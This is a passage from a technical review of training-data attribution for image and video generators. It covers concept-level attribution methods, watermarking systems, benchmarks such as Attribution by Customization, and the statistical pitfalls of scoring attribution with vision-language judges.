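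Another of their results suggests caution. Yao and colleagues recalculated the rankings of training examples after removing the image from the question. The correlation between the old and new rankings would have been near 1 if the image had made no difference, and near 0 if it had changed everything. It ranged from −0.56 to −0.80 across six settings, so examples near the top tended to move towards the bottom. They conclude that the image strongly affects which training data matter, but an artefact of the calculation seems at least as likely, because it is hard to see why removing an image would reverse a ranking.

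### Pointing to a place

When a concept occupies a definite part of an image, a method can restrict the calculation to that part. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a model's prediction to specific regions of specific training images. Bacha and George used this to find harmful examples behind wrong predictions and to show that models had learned to rely on irrelevant patches.

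For video, *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* restricts the calculation to movement. Software tracks how far each point moves between consecutive frames. The method then multiplies the diffusion loss at each point by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much the point moves, and computes gradients from the weighted loss, so a still background contributes almost nothing. To save time, the method replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, uses a single timestep for all clips, and compares the directions of the compressed gradients.

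To test this method, Wu and colleagues at NVIDIA chose 50 clips showing movements such as bouncing, rolling and floating, and used them to rank 10,000 candidate clips. They then fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on the top 10% and measured how much movement its new videos contained.

| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% |
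| All candidates | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| Random 10% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 10% with the most movement | 40.1% | 44.9% |
| Top 10%, without motion weights | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Top 10%, with motion weights | 47.6% | 48.3% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method isolates motion, and isolating it added about four points. Choosing the clips with the most movement didn't work nearly as well, so the method isn't just selecting for the amount of movement. In a direct comparison, people preferred the movement in videos from the weighted version 46.9% of the time and from the unweighted version 33.1% of the time. Smoothness scores hardly changed.

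These results show which clips are good to train on next, which is slightly different from showing which clips originally taught the model to generate movement. They also apply to the selected clips as a group. Still, they are stronger evidence of causation than a check that the top-ranked clips contain the right movement.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, go further and do without the model altogether. Their starting point is a formula for the ideal noise prediction. Given a noisy image and a finite training set, the best possible prediction is an average over all the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image. A model that followed this formula exactly could only reproduce its training images. Other researchers had shown that a network limited to small patches would instead assemble new pictures from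 pieces of many training images. The weight on a training patch $u$, when the network is denoising a patch $p$, is

$$w(u\mid p)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|p-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(-\|p-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}$$

where the sum covers every patch $v$ in the training set. Zhao and colleagues use these weights as attribution scores. They add noise to the generated picture, compare the patch around each pixel with all the training patches, and add up the 100 largest weights from each training image. They repeat this at five noise levels, with larger patches when there is more noise, and combine the results with those from a half-size copy of the picture.

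The scores measure resemblance, but they predict the effects of retraining much better than CLIP similarity does. The table gives the linear datamodeling score on generated pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 1.69% | 3.03% |
| TRAK | 2.20% | 7.02% |
| Patch comparison | 7.41% | 13.92% |
| D-TRAK | 11.05% | 16.84% |

Both gradient-based methods can do better than this, since Lin and colleagues report higher scores for them on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues chose their patch sizes by testing which ones best predicted the results of retraining, so they had to train many models to develop their method, although using it doesn't require this.

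The method scores each patch separately, so someone could trace just the part of a picture that contains a character. But it can't separate the character from the drawing style in those patches. The tests used only pictures no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, from models that don't take captions. Comparing raw patches may work less well for large pictures, in which two drawings of the same character can differ in every pixel. The method also gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of attribution as based on "perceived similarity", as when a person guesses which paintings inspired a new one. The method could help someone without access to a commercial generator, but only if they knew what was in its training set.

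### Planting a watermark in advance

The methods so far try to trace a finished picture back to its source, whereas watermarking requires preparation before the picture is made. *TokenTrace* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) assigns each registered concept, such as a character or an artist's style, a secret 16-bit string. When someone requests the concept, the software uses the string to slightly change both the numbers that represent the concept's name in the prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts. The picture looks almost the same, but a second network can recover the string from it. This network receives the picture and a question naming one concept, so it can check for a character and a style separately, even when they overlap.

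Accuracy is usually measured as how often the decoder recovers all 16 bits. TokenTrace's accuracy was 91.7% for pictures in 23 artistic styles and 90.4% for pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. It was 88.6% when a picture combined one customised object with one customised style, and 81.6% when it combined four ordinary concepts. CustomMark, an earlier system, scored 85.1% and 72.8% on those two tests. TokenTrace's watermark also survives ordinary editing fairly well. Accuracy on the artistic styles fell to 88.2% after JPEG compression and to 82.9% after random noise was added.

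These percentages are much higher than most for data attribution, but the task is easier. Finding the watermark shows that someone used the registered name in a system that adds watermarks, but not which training images taught the model to draw the character, or even that any of them did. If someone gets the same character by describing it in other words, or runs a copy of the generator without the watermarking software, the image will have no watermark.

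The accuracy figures also cover only pictures that contain a watermark. A company that wanted to use a watermark as evidence would need to know how often the decoder detects one that isn't there. False detections are a particular concern because the decoder is given the concept to look for. If each concept always has the same string, the decoder could learn to produce that string from the concept alone. Running the decoder on unmarked pictures would show whether this happens.

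ProMark, an older system, is more closely tied to training because it adds watermarks to the training images and trains the generator to preserve them. A watermark in a new picture then points to the group of training images that carried it. ProMark recovered the correct watermark for about 87% of pictures, for both styles and objects. But it must mark the images before training, so it can't help with a generator that already exists.

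The table compares what each method requires and what its score means.

| Method | Access needed | Concepts covered | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | Parameters and training images | Anything that prompts or a classifier can define | Estimated influence, ignoring gradient size |
| CADT | Activations and training images | Anything that can be swapped for an alternative in the condition | Similarity of the network's responses |
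| Probe with TRAK | Parameters, training images and labelled examples | Anything a probe can detect; tested on classifiers | Estimated influence on recognising the concept |
| Concept Influence | Parameters and training data | Probe directions and sparse features; tested on language models | Estimated influence on the concept's activation |
| Motion attribution | Parameters and training clips | Movement in video | Similarity of motion-weighted gradients |
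| Patch comparison | Training images only | Anything confined to part of the picture | Resemblance between patches |
| TokenTrace | Control over how pictures are generated | Registered concepts | Presence of the concept's watermark |

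## Which benchmarks have a known right answer?

Comparing attribution methods fairly requires pictures whose sources are known, but nobody knows the sources of an ordinary picture from a generator trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Tests with held-out combinations or relabelled animals can identify the training images that contain a concept or belong to the right group, but not the ones that affected the generated picture. Researchers can create a known source by teaching a trained generator a new concept from chosen exemplars, then use it to generate pictures of that concept. They mix the exemplars with many other images, called distractors, and check how highly each method ranks the exemplars.

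### Attribution by Customization

In 2023, Wang and colleagues built Attribution by Customization (AbC), the main benchmark with a known right answer. Customisation means tuning a generator on a few images so it can draw a particular thing. They used Custom Diffusion, which adjusts Stable Diffusion's cross-attention weights (the parameters that connect the caption to the picture) and gives the concept a new name, the token V\*. Each model took about six minutes to tune.

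For objects, each exemplar was a single photograph from ImageNet, with a caption such as "V\* cat". Wang and colleagues tuned 6,930 of these models, ten for each of 693 classes, after removing classes that the customised models drew badly. For styles, they tuned about 11,100 models on groups of images that users of Behance, a website where designers post their work, had judged to share a style. They tuned another 255 on paintings from the website Artchive. On average, a Behance model learned from about 7 images and an Artchive model from about 12.

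They then used two kinds of prompts. ChatGPT wrote scenes, such as "The V\* cat groomed itself meticulously". Templates combined each object with media such as watercolour or tattoo, and each style with objects such as flowers or rivers. In total, more than 18,000 models produced over 4 million images.

For each test picture, a method has to find the exemplars among a million random images from LAION-400M. The main measure is recall@10, on which a random ranking would score about 0.00001. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 when there are more than ten exemplars. For a painter with 12, the highest possible score is 0.83.

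Wang and colleagues also used AbC to tune image encoders for attribution. To test the encoders on unseen data, they kept 100 ImageNet classes and all the Artchive paintings out of the tuning and wrote separate test prompts. The held-out classes were easier even for untuned encoders. With ChatGPT prompts, untuned DINO had a recall@10 of 0.85 on the held-out classes and 0.47 on the others, so a high score on held-out classes is weak evidence that tuning generalises. The improvement from tuning is more informative. For DINO, it was 0.01 on the held-out classes and 0.04 on the others with ChatGPT prompts, and about 0.06 on both with the templates.

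### What the tuned encoders learn

The encoders rank candidates by how similar their vectors are to the generated picture's. Wang and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and trained two linear maps on its output, one for generated pictures and one for real images. The training moved each generated picture's vector closer to its exemplar's and away from those of other exemplars. They didn't use LAION images as wrong answers in training, because the maps could then have learned to tell ImageNet photographs from web images. Telling them apart could still help a method in the test, where the objects come from ImageNet and the distractors from LAION.

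The table gives average recall@10 before and after tuning on both objects and styles.

| Encoder | Objects, untuned | Objects, tuned | Styles, untuned | Styles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MoCo | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ALADIN | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

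DINO, ViT and MoCo had an advantage on objects because they had been trained on ImageNet images. Before tuning, ALADIN was worse at finding styles than most of the general encoders, even though it was designed to compare them. SSCD, which was designed to detect copies, was worse still.

Objects were harder to find when the medium changed. On the held-out classes, untuned DINO's recall fell from 0.85 with ChatGPT's scenes to 0.57 with the templates. Wang and colleagues point out that both birds and charcoal drawings are reasonable sources for a charcoal drawing of a bird. But only the exemplar of the bird counts as correct in AbC. They designed AbC for attributing whole images, and described attributing an image's components as an open challenge.

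One of their control experiments suggests that the tuned encoders mostly learn resemblance. They captioned real images automatically, generated pictures from the captions with an untuned Stable Diffusion, and trained the maps on the resulting pairs. The real images could have influenced the pictures only if they happened to be in Stable Diffusion's original training data. Training on these pairs still raised DINO's average recall@10 from 0.376 to 0.393, compared with 0.406 for the same number of customised pairs. It raised CLIP's from 0.271 to 0.359, compared with 0.363. Pairs with almost no influence to learn from therefore produced more than half of the improvement that customised pairs gave DINO, and nearly all of the improvement they gave CLIP.

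Wang and colleagues also convert the similarities into percentages. If $s$ is a candidate's similarity to the generated picture and $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity of any candidate, the candidate's share is proportional to

$$\max\!\big(0,\; e^{(s-s_{\max})/\tau}-\lambda\big)$$

They choose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ so that the shares match the known exemplars as closely as possible. The threshold $\lambda$ sets most images' shares to zero. Without this calibration, the million candidates would all get almost equal shares.

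These percentages estimate the probability that an image was an exemplar, though they could easily be mistaken for royalty shares. That probability has a clear meaning for a customised model, but an ordinary Stable Diffusion picture has no exemplar, so it is unclear what a score of 5% would mean for one of the model's training images.

### Concept-TRAK's version

Park and colleagues adapted AbC to test Concept-TRAK. Their version has 20 concepts, 20 generated pictures of each, and 100,000 LAION distractors instead of a million. They also used textual inversion, which freezes the generator's weights and learns only the token $\langle V\rangle$.

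Park and colleagues justify freezing the model by saying that people usually want to investigate concepts in one pretrained model. Freezing it also saves computation, because gradients depend on the weights. If each concept had its own tuned weights, they would have had to process the distractors 20 times, which for Concept-TRAK alone would have taken about 640 GPU-hours instead of 32.

Park and colleagues report that Concept-TRAK had a significantly higher recall@10 than TRAK, D-TRAK and the unlearning method. On the 48 ablation samples, it scored 0.955, against 0.04 for plain TRAK. For a tattoo of the $\langle V\rangle$ snake and a charcoal drawing of a $\langle V\rangle$ shark, the style led D-TRAK and the unlearning method to return unrelated images.

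The gap almost disappeared when each method averaged over 256 pictures, with Concept-TRAK, DAS and D-TRAK all scoring about 0.9. Park and colleagues label these scores precision@10, but they are probably recall. AbC's concepts typically have one or a few exemplars, and a concept with three can't have a precision@10 above 0.30.

Freezing the weights also changes what a high score means, although this is an inference from the set-up and not a measured result. An influence function estimates how the weights $\theta$ would differ if a training image had been absent. For these exemplars, the true difference is zero, because the weights were already fixed when Park and colleagues introduced them (unless an exemplar was also in Stable Diffusion's original training data). Removing an exemplar would change only the token's vector, $v$. The influence score for that change would be

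$$(\nabla_v V)^\top H_v^{-1}\,\nabla_v\mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta,v)$$

where $V$ is the utility and $H_v$ is the curvature of the exemplars' total loss with respect to $v$. Concept-TRAK uses gradients with respect to $\theta$ instead. It therefore estimates whether training the weights on an exemplar would make the model better at drawing $\langle V\rangle$. It probably would, because the exemplar shows $\langle V\rangle$. The same would be true of another photograph of the same snake that had no part in learning the token.

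The exemplars in this version work like a very detailed prompt. They specify which snake to draw, but the model learned how to draw snakes from its original training data. If any of the images it learned such markings from are among the 100,000 distractors, the benchmark counts them as wrong.

The test is still useful because it shows whether a method can separate the snake from the tattoo, as any concept-level method must. But it doesn't show that the top-ranked images changed the weights. The original AbC is better in this respect because customisation did change some of the weights.

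Captions could also make the test easier. If the exemplars' captions contain $\langle V\rangle$ when the software computes their gradients, those captions share a word with the query that appears in no LAION caption.

A simple control would help to separate influence from resemblance in the original AbC. Researchers could keep some photographs of the same object, or paintings by the same artist, out of tuning and add them to the candidates. A method that measures influence, and not just resemblance, should rank the exemplars above these lookalikes.

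### Matching without known pairs

If resemblance is enough to do well on AbC, an encoder shouldn't need labels showing which exemplar led to which generated image. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a method called Alignment and Disentanglement (A&D). It needs collections of generated and real images, but no information about how they correspond and no access to the generator.

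A&D starts with a pretrained encoder such as DINO, which already produces somewhat similar vectors for a generated mosque and a photograph of one. It then uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to learn two linear maps, one for each collection. The maps are meant to make the numbers in each vector vary independently, so that one number might track the type of building and another the viewpoint.

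This technique can find the components but not their order, so the fifth number might represent viewpoint in the real images and building type in the generated ones, which would ruin the comparison. To prevent this, both maps initially leave the vectors unchanged, and a penalty keeps them close to rotations.

The table gives average recall@5 for DINO, again with a million distractors. The object and style averages are calculated from the published results for each test case.

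| Version of DINO | Objects | Styles | All eight test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.523 | 0.166 | 0.345 |
| Tuned on pairs of objects and styles | 0.567 | 0.191 | 0.379 |
| Tuned on pairs of objects only | 0.578 | 0.196 | 0.387 |
| A&D, without pairs | 0.583 | 0.188 | 0.386 |

Liu and colleagues compare A&D with the second row and conclude that it outperforms tuning on known pairs. They attribute the lower score from tuning to ambiguity in the pairs. But in the third row, from the original AbC results, tuning on object pairs alone does as well as A&D overall and slightly better on styles. A&D also does worse than tuning on pairs when both start from CLIP, averaging 0.259 compared with 0.315. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on both images and text makes it less suitable for matching images to each other.

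So A&D roughly matches supervised tuning with a good encoder, even though it uses no known pairs. This supports the view that high AbC scores don't require information about influence. The third row also supports it, because object pairs improved DINO's recall on styles more than style pairs did (0.196, compared with 0.189), as one would expect if the maps mainly learn how generated pictures differ from real ones.

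A&D needs only the images, so it could help an artist who suspects that a closed commercial generator has copied a painting. However, A&D would give the painting the same score whether or not the generator had trained on it.

### Finding the right part of an image

AbC's exemplars are whole images, but a photograph of a cat usually includes other things, such as a sofa or a garden. Nguyen and colleagues built a benchmark in which the right answer is a particular region of a training image. They customised Stable Diffusion 2.1 with Break-a-Scene, which can learn a concept from one marked part of a single image, and then generated the concept in new scenes. GPT wrote the prompts for each group of objects so that the settings would make sense.

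Each positive example pairs an object in a generated picture with the exemplar region it came from. Nguyen and colleagues assume that this region contributed more than any other and did not contribute to the other queries. Negative examples pair the same object with images used to teach other concepts, so if the query shows one black cat, an image of a different black cat counts as wrong.

They trained a detector on these examples, starting from CountGD, a model that finds and counts objects in images. The detector receives the generated picture, its prompt and one training image. It draws a box around the region it identifies as the source and scores that region. The detector first learns to draw the box from positive examples alone, then learns to score the region from both positive and negative examples.

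Nguyen and colleagues report the detector's results on a dataset with a wide range of objects from the LVIS image collection.

| Measure | CountGD before training on the dataset | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.0491 | 0.0968 |
| InverseRank@5 | 0.0749 | 0.1534 |
| Box accuracy | 43% | 72% |

The trained detector ranked the right image first in just under one in ten cases. InverseRank@5 gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/5 for fifth. Given the two scores, the right image must have been in the top five between 21% and 38% of the time. The detector was much better at locating the object than at identifying which image it came from. An ordinary counting model achieved about half the recall without training on attribution, presumably by detecting similar objects.

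Results were better on a simpler dataset with ten categories (nine kinds of animals, plus teddy bears), where the right image was in the top five 46% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the detector did much better than image-level methods, including AbC's encoders and unlearning. When they traced a bench in a Japanese tea room, an AbC encoder gave a high rank to an image with a similar tree in the background. The comparison favours the detector, which was trained on this task while the image-level methods were used unchanged, but the tree match is still a problem for anyone interested only in the bench.

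Because the detector handles only objects, the benchmark can't test the separation of style from content that motivated much of the work on concepts.

The detector is also too slow to search a large training set by itself. It processes five images per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older graphics card. At that speed, checking the 400 million images in LAION-400M for one query would take about two and a half years. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering the candidates first with a faster method such as AbC's.

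### Customisation and pretraining

In all these benchmarks, the generator learns the concept last, from one or a few images, usually under a name that no other image has. It learns an ordinary concept such as "cat" from many thousands of captioned images mixed in with the rest of its training set. Removing one of those images would hardly affect the concept, whereas a particular cat learned from a single image would be lost if that image were removed. A method that is good at finding one dominant source may therefore be poor at ranking thousands of weak ones.

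Wang and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They argued that no method existed for finding the true sources of a generated picture, and that retraining large generators many times was computationally infeasible. They could, however, add a known influence at the end of training thousands of times. They also acknowledged that the original training images still influence the customised pictures, so the exemplars are only part of the right answer. Park and colleagues agree that the approach doesn't represent large-scale training well, but call it the most reliable test of concept-level attribution for current text-to-image models.

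The argument about cost is still reasonable for a model as large as Stable Diffusion, but weaker for smaller ones. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024), a later paper by many of the same researchers, tested its unlearning method by retraining from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained their fast search embedding on that method's rankings instead of AbC's exemplars.

In the AbC paper, Wang and colleagues partly tested the gap by tuning Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated MS-COCO photographs. Each photograph has several captions, so they used one for tuning and the others to generate test pictures. Encoders that did well on AbC also tended to do well at finding sets of 10 or 100 photographs, but the relationship was weaker for 1,000.

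The decline is a bad sign for training sets of 400 million images, although the scoring may explain part of it. The scoring counts every photograph used for tuning as a source of every test picture. With 1,000 unrelated photographs, most have little to do with any given test picture, so an encoder may be right to rank them low.

Nguyen and colleagues tested another part of the gap, whether customisation changes how a generator's pictures look. They generated a picture with the original model, customised the model on that picture, and generated a second one. Across 100 pairs, the average similarity between the two pictures was 0.95 by CLIP and 0.88 by DINO. When they customised the model on a real photograph of the same kind of object instead, the figures were 0.93 and 0.82. They conclude that the gap is minimal.

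These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two pictures from the original model are when they share a prompt. They do make it plausible that a detector trained on customised pictures would also work on ordinary ones. But the check doesn't show that attribution works equally well for both, because two models can produce similar-looking cats even if one learned from a single cat photograph and the other from a million.

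## How is precision measured when the true sources are unknown?

No one knows which training images taught Stable Diffusion a concept from its original training, such as "cat". Researchers usually ask a vision-language model whether each of the ten highest-ranked training images contains the concept, and precision@10 is the share of yes answers. These answers replace the labels that came with the coloured shapes and the faces.

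Park and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, as the judge for Concept-TRAK. They asked it whether an image contained the concept and told it to answer only yes or no. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the candidates were 100,000 images from LAION. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check and say the scores are for comparing methods, not for measuring absolute quality.

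### Big cats, graffiti and Pikachu

In one test, Park and colleagues generated eight pictures of each of five similar-looking animals from plain prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and traced each picture separately. They also averaged the query gradients over 256 pictures of each animal.

| Animal | Concept-TRAK, single pictures | Concept-TRAK, averaged | DAS, averaged | D-TRAK, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
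| Cat | 0.925 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger | 0.662 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jaguar | 0.188 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Leopard | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.480 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On single pictures, DAS and D-TRAK scored 0 for every animal. These zeros probably have more to do with noisy gradients from single pictures than with mixing up concepts, so they aren't decisive evidence for isolating the concept. The prompts named only the animal, so there was no drawing style to separate from it. A whole-image method should find at least a few cats for a plain photograph of a cat, and both methods found only cats when they averaged over 256 pictures.

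The next test did combine concepts. For 32 pictures of cats and dogs drawn as graffiti or stained glass, Concept-TRAK scored 0.934 on the animal and 0.919 on the style, while no other method reached 0.05 on either. For Pikachu and the Simpsons in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, it scored 0.581 on both the character and the style, and the others scored 0.

The artist-style scores are harder to interpret because an image judged to "contain" Van Gogh could show one of his paintings, a modern imitation or a mug with his face on it.

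Concept-TRAK sometimes returns other cartoon characters for the Simpsons. The judge would answer no to those images, which may account for some of the missing points.

### Cats and dogs in paintings

Zhang and colleagues used a judge from the same Qwen family in their test of cats and dogs in painted styles, which used paintings from the ArtBench collection. They used the judge to check whether each generated picture showed both the requested animal and the requested style, and only 11 of 32 passed for the two-style set and 30 of 80 for the five-style set. They also used it to check whether each training painting contained the animal, but took the paintings' style labels from ArtBench.

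CADT's first-ranked painting had the right style for all 11 pictures in the two-style set and for 27 of the 30 in the five-style set. It showed the right animal for 1 of the 11 and 9 of the 30. No whole-image method put the right animal first for any picture.

Using the same judge to check both the generated pictures and the training images limits what these figures cover. If the judge has trouble recognising a cat in a Japanese woodblock print, it will discard generated pictures of such cats and also reject the training prints that show them, so the results will describe only animals that it recognises reliably.

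### What would a random or a perfect ranking score?

Chance is again the concept's prevalence, but for a rare concept there is also a ceiling on precision. If $M$ of the $N$ candidate images show the concept and the score covers the top $k$, then

$$\text{chance}=\frac{M}{N},\qquad \text{ceiling}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{k}\right)$$

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates show a cat. Random selection would then score 0.01 on average and the maximum would be 1, so Concept-TRAK's 0.925 for cats is far above chance and close to the maximum. But if only 4 candidates show a jaguar, precision@10 can't exceed 0.4, so the method's 0.188 for jaguars is nearly half the maximum. Comparing the two scores directly would make the method look five times worse at jaguars than at cats, even though much of the difference would come from having fewer jaguar images to find.

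Such a shortage is quite possible. A random pool of 100,000 images from a collection of 400 million includes one in every 4,000 images, so even if the full collection had 16,000 pictures of jaguars, the pool would contain about four.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling on precision may be below 1.0, but they don't report the ceiling or the prevalence for any concept. Concept-TRAK's averaged ranking for jaguars included four images that the judge accepted. If the judge was right, the pool had at least four jaguars, so the ceiling was at least 0.4. By the same reasoning, the pool had at least six leopards. A shortage of matching images could therefore explain only part of the low scores on single pictures.

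Chance matters more for common concepts, such as ArtBench's five styles, where it is about 20%. One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the distance from chance to the ceiling a method covers:

$$\frac{\text{precision}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

Corrected for a chance rate of 20%, CADT's precision@10 of 88.67% on style becomes (0.887 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.86. Its precision on animals can't be corrected this way because Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the paintings show a cat or a dog. In the two-style set, CADT's precision@10 on animals was 6.36%, which would be about three times chance if 2% of the paintings showed the right animal, but about equal to chance if 6% did.

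The number of candidates a method has to search can greatly change its score. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used TRAK to find the sentences behind facts a language model had learned. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 when the candidates included 300 wrong sentences per fact, but only 0.001 when they included all 19.6 million sentences.

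### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of images with the concept that it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of images without the concept that it rejects. If the true precision is $\theta$, the reported precision will on average be

$$p=q_1\,\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the judge misses 10% of the images that show the concept and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. A true precision of 0.60 then becomes 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.56. Solving for $\theta$ reverses the error:

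$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.56+0.95-1}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.51}{0.85}=0.60$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an imperfect judge raises low scores and lowers high ones. With the error rates above, a method scores too high if its true precision is below one third and too low if it is above. A method that returns only wrong images would score 0.05 and a perfect one 0.90, so the gap between good and bad methods looks smaller than it is.

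Estimating the two rates requires labeling some images by hand. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.05 from the judge alone with 100 images that contain the concept and 100 that don't. Labeling these would take an afternoon, but Park and colleagues don't report any error rates for their judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge is poor. If both rates were 0.60, the denominator would be 0.20, and an error of 0.02 in the reported score would become an error of 0.10 in the corrected one.

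A harder problem is that the judge's error rates depend on the images. Across the five animals, DAS and D-TRAK scored 0 on single pictures, which suggests that the judge rarely mistakes an unrelated image for a big cat. It may do much worse at telling a leopard from a jaguar. If it accepted 20% of leopards as jaguars, a ranking of ten leopards and no jaguars would score 0.20 on average, slightly more than Concept-TRAK's 0.188. Measuring error rates on random images would not reveal this problem.

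One solution is to check samples of each method's own results. Chang and colleagues did something similar for a judge that decided whether a passage supported a fact. They examined 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found that 13% of the acceptances and 11% of the rejections were wrong. These percentages are shares of the judge's answers, so they need a different correction. With the same rates, a reported precision of 0.56 would become 0.56 × 0.87 + 0.44 × 0.11, or about 0.54.

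### How much can a few pictures show?

CADT's 9.09% for the first-ranked animal in the two-style set is one success in 11 attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=1/11$ and $n=11$, it runs from about 2% to 38%. The whole-image methods had no successes in 11, which gives an interval from 0 to 26%, so the result doesn't show that CADT is better. The five-style set is more convincing. Nine successes in 30 give an interval from 17% to 48%, and none in 30 gives 0 to 11%.

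Precision@10 counts ten images for each picture, but those ten tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on the same query gradient. Concept-TRAK's 0.188 for jaguars corresponds to 15 yes answers out of 80. If these were independent, the interval would run from 12% to 29%. If the ten images for each picture always agreed, there would be only eight independent results, and the interval would run from about 4% to 53%. The right interval lies somewhere between these two.

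Resampling whole pictures, each with all ten of its images, gives a confidence interval for precision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for reviews of scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments were similar. The study resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's comments together. Each time, it also varied the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70 similar pairs accepted) and specificity (91 of 94 dissimilar pairs rejected), so the final interval covers uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's errors.

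The averaged results for the big cats are even less certain, because each comes from a single list of ten images. For jaguars, Concept-TRAK scores 0.40 and DAS scores 0.30, a difference of one image.

### A caption search could score just as well

Even a perfect judge can only show that an image contains the concept. A search for captions that include the word "cat" could score close to 1.0 here, beating Concept-TRAK's 0.925, without using the generator. Similarly, looking up "red" in the labels would be enough for the coloured shapes.

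Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a caption search alongside their precision scores, so readers cannot tell whether their methods find more than a caption search would. This is a particular concern for Concept-TRAK because its loss for training images includes a caption, so some of its success may come from matching words.

The closest comparison is the whole-image test on MS-COCO by Wang and colleagues. One baseline used CLIP's text encoder to rank training images by how similar their captions were to the prompt. Retraining without its top 500 images raised the loss on the generated picture by 3.82 thousandths, compared with 3.51 thousandths for random removal. Choosing images by caption similarity was therefore only slightly better than picking at random. A search for a single word might do better or worse, since these prompts described whole scenes.

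Language-model researchers have used text search as a baseline for years. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) includes BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, to show how well one can trace facts without access to the model. Chang and colleagues later compared BM25 with TrackStar, their gradient-based method, on 5,415 facts and the 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the right answer.

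| Method | MRR | Supporting passage in top 10 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embedding) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose (+0.52%, compared with +0.90%). Ranking the two methods by precision therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by influence.

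However, this measure of influence favours gradient methods, because one extra training step moves the model along the passage's gradient and TrackStar chooses passages by comparing gradients. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect when it is trained on again at the end. The experiment therefore shows that presence and influence can differ, but it doesn't establish which passages the model originally learned from.

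### When a wrong image may be a real source

Park and colleagues defend the test more narrowly, arguing that an image without the concept is a clear failure of attribution, so precision can at least expose bad methods. This is reasonable when the images are unrelated to the query. If a query about cats returns shoes and kitchen tiles, the ranking is almost certainly wrong, regardless of how a caption search would have scored. High precision is still weak evidence of influence.

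Their own explanation of the jaguar results makes even this less certain. Some of the images Concept-TRAK returned for jaguars showed other animals, such as tigers, which they describe as having similar spotted patterns (tigers actually have stripes). They suggest the model may have learned to draw jaguars partly from similar-looking animals. If so, a tiger image could be a real source, and the judge would be lowering Concept-TRAK's score for finding it.

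The other cartoon characters in the Simpsons results could also be real sources, since a model might learn bold outlines and flat colours from many cartoons. Park and colleagues treat the cartoons as errors and the tigers as possible sources, but they have no test to tell errors from sources. The company that owns the Simpsons would have little use for another studio's characters even if they were real sources.

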